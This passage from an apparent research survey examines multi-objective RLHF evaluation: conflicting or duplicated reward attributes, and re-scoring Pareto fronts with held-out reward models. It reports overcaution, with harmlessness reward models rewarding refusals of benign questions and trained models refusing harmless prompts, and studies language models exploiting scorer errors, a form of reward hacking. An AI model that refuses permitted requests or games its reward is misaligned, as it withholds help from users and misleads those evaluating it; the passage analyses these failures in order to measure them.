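For summaries, Lee and colleagues replaced the GPT-2 model that scored quality with a larger public reward model based on DeBERTa. The agreement rate moved by only 0.2 percentage points, but MAESTRO's front shrank to a single point, and its summaries were nearly identical whatever weights the prompt gave. MORLHF's models spread out only slightly. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models rank responses almost independently, which leaves little to trade off. This can't be the whole explanation, because the front did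 not collapse with the GPT-2 model, which had nearly the same agreement rate.

A difference in units can't fully explain it either. The preference vectors include both ends, where only one reward counts, so if the attributes conflicted, MORLHF's two end models would be far apart even with mismatched scales. More likely, training on either reward led to similar summaries. The agreement rate is an easy first check for conflict, but it predicts the length of the front poorly because it describes typical responses from the starting model and doesn't show whether the best responses for one attribute are also good for the other.

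Gupta and colleagues used the same Reddit data with different scorers and report a clear conflict between the attributes. Their factual-consistency model scored concise summaries higher, while their quality model scored comprehensive ones higher. They chose anti-correlated rewards and got a spread-out front. Both groups called their attributes something like summary quality and faithfulness, so the two results would seem contradictory to a reader who went only by the names.

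### Does a harmlessness model measure harmlessness?

The harmlessness model that Lee and colleagues used on Anthropic's data gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A different harmlessness model penalised the same refusals. If the first model defines the harmlessness axis, a language model can score higher by refusing more questions, including harmless ones.

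In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested this kind of reward model more broadly. They trained 54 small reward models, using three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 and three random seeds. A third were trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, a third on its harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. They then ran the models on public benchmarks where the better response is known. Every test in the table offers two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

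| Test | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (easy): prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answer to Alpaca-7B's | 87% | 18% | 88% |
| LLMBar (natural): prefer the answer that follows the instruction | 61% | 44% | 57% |
| LLMBar (neighbor): reject a good answer to a similar but different instruction | 23% | 74% | 21% |
| LLMBar (manual): reject a misleading answer chosen by hand | 21% | 65% | 21% |
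| XSTest: refuse unsafe requests | 12% | 99% | 86% |
| XSTest: answer safe requests that only sound alarming | 91% | 6% | 64% |

Surprisingly, harmlessness-trained models did much better than helpfulness-trained ones on the adversarial LLMBar tests, which are meant to measure helpfulness. They also led, by smaller margins, on tests of factual accuracy, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust against answers that only look helpful.

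The other rows suggest that the harmlessness-trained models mark down detailed, eager answers rather than spot answers that ignore the instruction. If they were good at spotting such answers, they should also do well on the natural LLMBar comparisons, but they scored 44% there. On AlpacaEval they preferred the much weaker model's answer four times out of five. A tendency to mark down detailed answers would explain both results. It leads to the right choice when someone has designed the detailed answer as a trap, but not when the detailed answer is better. The helpfulness-trained models have the opposite tendency and fail when the detailed answer is the trap.

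An experiment inside the reward models fits this reading. Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the 10% of neurons most active on harmlessness data, which raised accuracy on the easy AlpacaEval pairs by 18 points and lowered it on the LLMBar neighbor test by 12. Switching off the corresponding neurons in helpfulness-trained models lowered AlpacaEval accuracy by 18 points and raised neighbor accuracy by 8. If the harmlessness neurons had detected bad answers in general, switching them off should have lowered accuracy on both tests.

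The findings apply closely to the fronts discussed so far, because Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness models were also GPT-2 large models trained on Anthropic's data. In Tanwar and Atanasova's tests, harmlessness-trained models of that size preferred the proper answer on only 3% of the safe but alarming XSTest requests. So part of the −0.65 correlation between harmlessness and helpfulness probably reflects disagreement about whether to answer at all. That conflict is real for dangerous requests, but for safe ones it comes only from the reward models. The agreement rate was almost the same on BeaverTails, where most prompts invite harm, as on Anthropic's more mixed prompts, which suggests that the models don't respond mainly to danger.

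Larger reward models may not behave this way. The largest one in the study had 1.7 billion parameters, and many developers now use far larger reward models or language models as judges. Researchers can still apply the study's method to these models. Before plotting a front, they can run each attribute model on pairs where the answer is known, including some that the attribute and its likely shortcut would rank in opposite orders.

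Training one reward model on both attributes doesn't solve the problem. On the adversarial tests, the models trained on both did no better than the helpfulness-trained ones. About half of the neurons important for one attribute were also important for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from the helpfulness-trained and harmlessness-trained models into the combined model tended to push its harmlessness choices in opposite directions. Even when the combined model picked the right response, its scores were closer to zero than those of the single-attribute models. Using it as an attribute model would therefore change the scale of the axis as well as its meaning.

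### When two attributes count the same quality twice

Scores from different attribute models can also be too strongly correlated. The table shows how strongly the human ratings in HelpSteer2 and the older HelpSteer dataset correlated with the helpfulness rating of the same response. A correlation of 1 would make the two ratings interchangeable for ranking responses.

| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
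|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Correctness nearly duplicates helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.943 between the two. Individual annotators agreed with each other about helpfulness at 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging three annotators' ratings would be more reliable, but the helpfulness averages from two such panels would still correlate at only about 0.92. Part of the overlap between correctness and helpfulness may come from the same annotators rating both attributes together.

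Suppose a developer weights helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness equally. If all three have the same spread, helpfulness and correctness are highly correlated, and harmlessness is unrelated to either, the weighted sum has a correlation of 0.88 with helpfulness and 0.45 with harmlessness. If all three attributes were unrelated, each correlation would be 0.58. Because helpfulness and correctness both largely measure answer quality, the developer has in effect put two-thirds of the weight on it. Weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 would restore the balance between answer quality and harmlessness.

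A duplicated attribute can also change which model has the larger hypervolume. For example, if model E scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for harmlessness, and model F scores 0.5 and 0.7, F has the larger area measured from zero, 0.35 against 0.32. If quality is counted twice, as helpfulness and correctness, E has the larger volume, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.256 against 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175.

Adding an exact copy of an attribute does not change which checkpoints dominate others, but a near copy adds noise that can make a dominated checkpoint appear undominated by chance. The extra axis also wastes training runs, because the 66 preference vectors for three attributes contain only 11 different weights on harmlessness. Most of the MORLHF runs would therefore differ mainly in how they split the remaining weight between two nearly identical scores.

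The HelpSteer figures also show that correlations depend on the responses. Coherence predicted helpfulness less well in the newer dataset, probably because its responses came from stronger models and were nearly all coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4. Verbosity had predicted helpfulness weakly and now barely predicted it at all, even though the responses were three times as long. A developer therefore has to measure the correlations on the models being compared rather than take them from a published dataset.

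Training can also make two attributes diverge. A language model trained hard on correctness might learn to make very few claims, which would keep its answers correct but make them less helpful. Developers who merge the two attributes into one weight should still score them separately at every checkpoint, and return to separate weights if the scores start to diverge.

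## What happens to a front when reward models not used in training score it?

Researchers often use the same attribute models to train the language models and to score them for the plot. This favours any method whose language models have learned to exploit the attribute models' mistakes. Researchers can check for this by rescoring the same responses with a held-out scorer, an attribute model that was not used to train any of the models being compared.

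### Why training scorers overstate progress

Suppose an attribute model's score r for a response is the response's real quality q plus an error e. Training on r makes high-scoring responses more likely, both the good ones and the ones that the attribute model overrates. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the known solution to the KL-penalised problem raises the average of any quantity z by

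rise in z = Cov(z, r) / β

This is the earlier covariance formula, which is exact in this case. If the errors e are unrelated to quality q, real quality rises by Var(q)/β, while the average score rises by (Var(q) + Var(e))/β. With β = 1, Var(q) = 1 and Var(e) = 0.5, real quality rises by 1.0 but the plotted average score rises by 1.5.

If the scorer overstates every method's gains by 50%, the methods are still ranked correctly. The ranking can be wrong when some methods exploit the scorer more than others, as in this invented comparison.

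| | Real rise in quality | Rise on A's training scorer | Rise on a scorer with unrelated errors | Rise on a scorer with partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, trained on the scorer | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Method B, trained on human comparisons | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Method B is better, but the scorer used to train method A ranks A higher. A held-out scorer whose errors are unrelated to the training scorer's ranks B higher. In the last column, the held-out scorer's errors have a covariance of 0.3 with the training scorer's, which is enough to keep A ranked higher.

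Testing on new prompts doesn't solve this problem. It shows whether a model has memorised its training prompts, but a model that has learned to exploit a scorer can do so on new prompts too.

### A common practice and its defence

Several of the fronts described so far, including the main results of Lee and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, were scored by the same reward models used in training. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) states that its evaluation uses the same reward and cost models as its fine-tuning, where a cost model scores how harmful a response is. On one of its test sets, the model trained only for helpfulness scored highest on helpfulness, and the model trained only for harmlessness scored highest on harmlessness. This shows that training worked as intended, but it would also happen with an inaccurate reward model.

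*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) compares methods by their average rewards on a test set, apparently the same rewards it used in training. With GPT-2, its method averaged a sentiment reward of 2.32, compared with 1.62 for MORLHF. The lead could come from better text or from text that the sentiment model overrates. Length, another of its rewards, is less prone to this error because a program can count words without a learned model.

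When evaluating MOC, He and colleagues defend the practice as standard in RLHF. They argue that reward models can stand in for human preferences because they are trained on human preference pairs, but concede that human evaluation would provide stronger evidence.

The weakness in this defence is that the responses change during training. A reward model may agree well with people on responses like those it learned from, but training moves the language model towards whatever scores highest, where overrated responses are more common. The harmlessness model that Lee and colleagues used in training was imperfect even before this shift. Its Hugging Face model card, *gpt2 large harmless reward model*, reports an accuracy of about 74% on test data.

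Small leads between methods are the most doubtful. On harmlessness and helpfulness, He et al. report a hypervolume of 10.22 for MOC, 9.26 for RiC, 9.05 for MORLHF and 8.91 for rewarded soups. RiC leads MORLHF by about 2%, and a different pair of reward models could easily reverse that order.

### MAESTRO and RiC under new scorers

Lee and colleagues tested their own method, MAESTRO, this way. They took the responses that each method had already generated for the harmlessness and helpfulness fronts and rescored them with one new reward model for each attribute, on both BeaverTails and Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

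MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both datasets. RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues explain that RiC learns to reproduce target scores from particular reward models, so it depends on those models more than the other methods do.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the simple model above, responses that score 3 points above the mean have, on average, 2 points of extra quality and 1 point of error. Fine-tuning a model to produce such responses therefore copies some of the scorer's mistakes. But two-thirds of the gain is real, the same share as for method A, which maximises the score directly, so something else must explain why RiC lost more than the reinforcement learning methods. RiC may have picked up superficial features of high-scoring responses, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

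RiC already had the lowest hypervolume for this pair of attributes on BeaverTails before re-scoring with held-out reward models, so the re-scoring didn't reveal problems in a method that had looked strong.

The MAESTRO result is some evidence that the method's lead doesn't depend heavily on its training scorers, since such a lead could have disappeared under new ones. But Lee and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, used only one new scorer per attribute, and plotted the results without reporting hypervolumes for the re-scored fronts. They re-scored only one pair of attributes, so MAESTRO's larger lead, on humor and helpfulness, remains untested with new scorers.

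### How refusals bent the front

On Anthropic's data, the held-out reward models changed the shape of every front. The harmlessness model used in training had given positive scores to needless refusals, such as the yogurt one described earlier, but the held-out harmlessness model gave them negative scores. The language models refused this way when harmlessness had most of the weight, so the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both attributes.

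In an invented example, half the prompts are risky and half are benign. The training and held-out harmlessness scorers both give +2 for refusing a risky prompt and −2 for answering it. On benign prompts, the training scorer gives +2 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, while the held-out scorer gives −1 for a refusal and +1 for an answer. The helpfulness score is +2 for an answer and −1 for a refusal on every prompt.

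| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, training scorer | Harmlessness, held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 2.00 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Refuses risky prompts | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Also refuses half the benign prompts | −0.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Refuses everything | −1.00 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

All four models are on the front with the training scorer, but with the held-out scorer the second model dominates the last two. Half of the apparent range of trade-offs came from the training scorer rewarding needless refusals.

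Lee and colleagues note that the flaw affects all the methods, because they all trained on the same harmlessness model. But it may not affect them equally. The method that responds most strongly to a high weight on harmlessness will refuse more benign questions than the others, so its score will drop the most under the held-out scorer. A method can therefore look worse after re-scoring because it followed its training rewards closely.

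BeaverTails is treated as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusal is the correct response. If every prompt in the example were risky, the two scorers would agree completely, but only because none of the prompts would test the flaw.

BeaverTails also contains some harmless questions. One asks about animals to hunt for fun, which is legal in many places, but MAESTRO refused to answer it when all the weight was on harmlessness. As with win rates, a better test would include both harmful and harmless prompts, with separate results for each.

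### Larger reward models, language models and people as judges

Another option is to score with a stronger reward model than the one used for training. Takakura and colleagues trained their language models with reward models based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Because human raters are costly, they followed earlier work and scored the results with reward models based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, calling these scores "golden rewards." They evaluated the language models on 1,000 prompts from the validation set of Anthropic's data.

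A separate judge is especially important for the IAMA method, because its advantage appears only with best-of-N sampling, and the highest-scoring response tends to be one that the selecting model overrates. If scores are normally distributed and the judge's scores have a 0.7 correlation with the selecting model's, the best of four responses averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean on the selecting model but only 0.72 on the judge. Using the selecting model as the judge would then overstate the benefit of sampling by more than 40%.

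IAMA's front stayed ahead under the larger judges, so its lead didn't depend on evaluating with the reward models used in training. This doesn't show that people would agree with those judges, and the two sets of reward models may share some errors because both come from the Qwen family. Comparing the two sets of scores for the same responses would show how much of the gain disappeared with the larger judges.

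Some of the studies described earlier used language models or people as judges instead. MODPO stayed ahead of MORLHF, and MO-ODPO stayed ahead of its baselines, when language models replaced the training scorers. Liang and colleagues collected human rankings for only one model per method, not for whole fronts.

Human raters rarely score a whole front, partly because it takes so long. Six methods, eleven preference vectors and 1,000 prompts produce 66,000 responses, and rating them all on one attribute at one minute each would take 1,100 hours. Human raters are more useful for checking a small set of responses where the choice of scorer matters.

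### What agreement and disagreement prove

Two scorers can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Suppose each scorer matches people's choices on 74% of response pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on about 62% of pairs and are right on 89% of those. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair but are right on only 74%. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, unless the developer knows that the scorers have different flaws.

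Shared training data is one likely source of common errors. The training scorers in the MAESTRO experiment learned from HH-RLHF, and the held-out harmlessness scorer is a public model by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa. The Hugging Face card for another of Corrêa's reward models lists HH-RLHF among its training data, so some overlap is plausible for the held-out scorer but not established. The two harmlessness models gave the yogurt refusal opposite scores, so they don't share every error.

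If there is overlap, part of MAESTRO's lead could have the same explanation as method A's in the first table, which persisted after re-scoring because the new scorer shared some of the old one's errors. This matters less when comparing MAESTRO with the other methods trained on the same rewards, unless MAESTRO exploits the shared errors more than they do.

When two scorers disagree about a pair, it's often unclear which one is right. If each is 74% accurate, they're equally likely to be right. If the held-out scorer is instead 85% accurate and its errors are independent of the other's, it's right in only about 67% of disagreements. The yogurt case is easier to judge only because the question is obviously harmless.

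Overall accuracy may also be a poor guide to accuracy on one attribute. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) observes that reward model tests typically don't report performance on each preference dimension. It introduces MRMBench, a benchmark with six tasks for different dimensions, and finds that reward models often struggle to capture several at once. A held-out scorer that ranks highly overall could still be the less accurate one on harmlessness.

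### A procedure for re-scoring

1. **Keep the responses.** Save every response with its prompt, method, preference vector and original scores. Generating new responses would mix the effect of the new scorer with random variation in the text.

2. **Choose the new scorers before seeing their results.** Use at least two per attribute if possible, from different developers and with different training data. Test every scorer, including the original ones, on pairs with known answers, including benign questions that one response refuses.

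3. **Compare the order of the methods.** Compute each method's hypervolume and inner product separately for each set of scorers. Since the scorers have different units, compare the order of the methods and the differences relative to the variation between training runs, not the raw numbers. If the original lead was smaller than that variation, a reversal says little about the scorers.

4. **Compare the shape of each front.** Count how many models remain undominated and check whether a higher weight on an attribute still gives a higher score on it. Kendall's tau, which He and colleagues use in a related way, measures this as the share of model pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order. In the refusal example, tau for harmlessness falls from 1 with the training scorer to 0 with the held-out one. The original front would look perfectly controllable even though half of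 it is an artefact.

5. **Read the responses on which the scorers disagree most.** For each prompt, rank all the saved responses by each scorer and sort them by the difference in rank. Ranking within a prompt avoids the problem that the scores have no common zero across prompts. Read the largest differences in both directions without knowing which method wrote each response, and note what the responses have in common, such as refusals, length or copied text.

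The last step would have found the yogurt refusals quickly, because they rank near the top with one harmlessness model and near the bottom with the other. But a flaw that both models overrate won't appear among the disagreements, so the developer should also read a random sample of responses that both rank highly. If 5% of those responses share a flaw, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

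Where the readers find a consistent pattern, the developer can ask people to compare more responses of that kind. About 200 comparisons are enough to estimate, to within 7 percentage points, how often people agree with one scorer over the other. If people agree more often with the held-out scorer, the developer can correct or replace the training scorer and train again, because re-scoring changes the plot but not the models.

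If a developer has used a scorer to choose settings or checkpoints, some of the chosen models may be ones the scorer overrates, even if no model was trained directly on its scores. Developers should therefore keep at least one scorer unused until the final comparison, to check the new training run independently.
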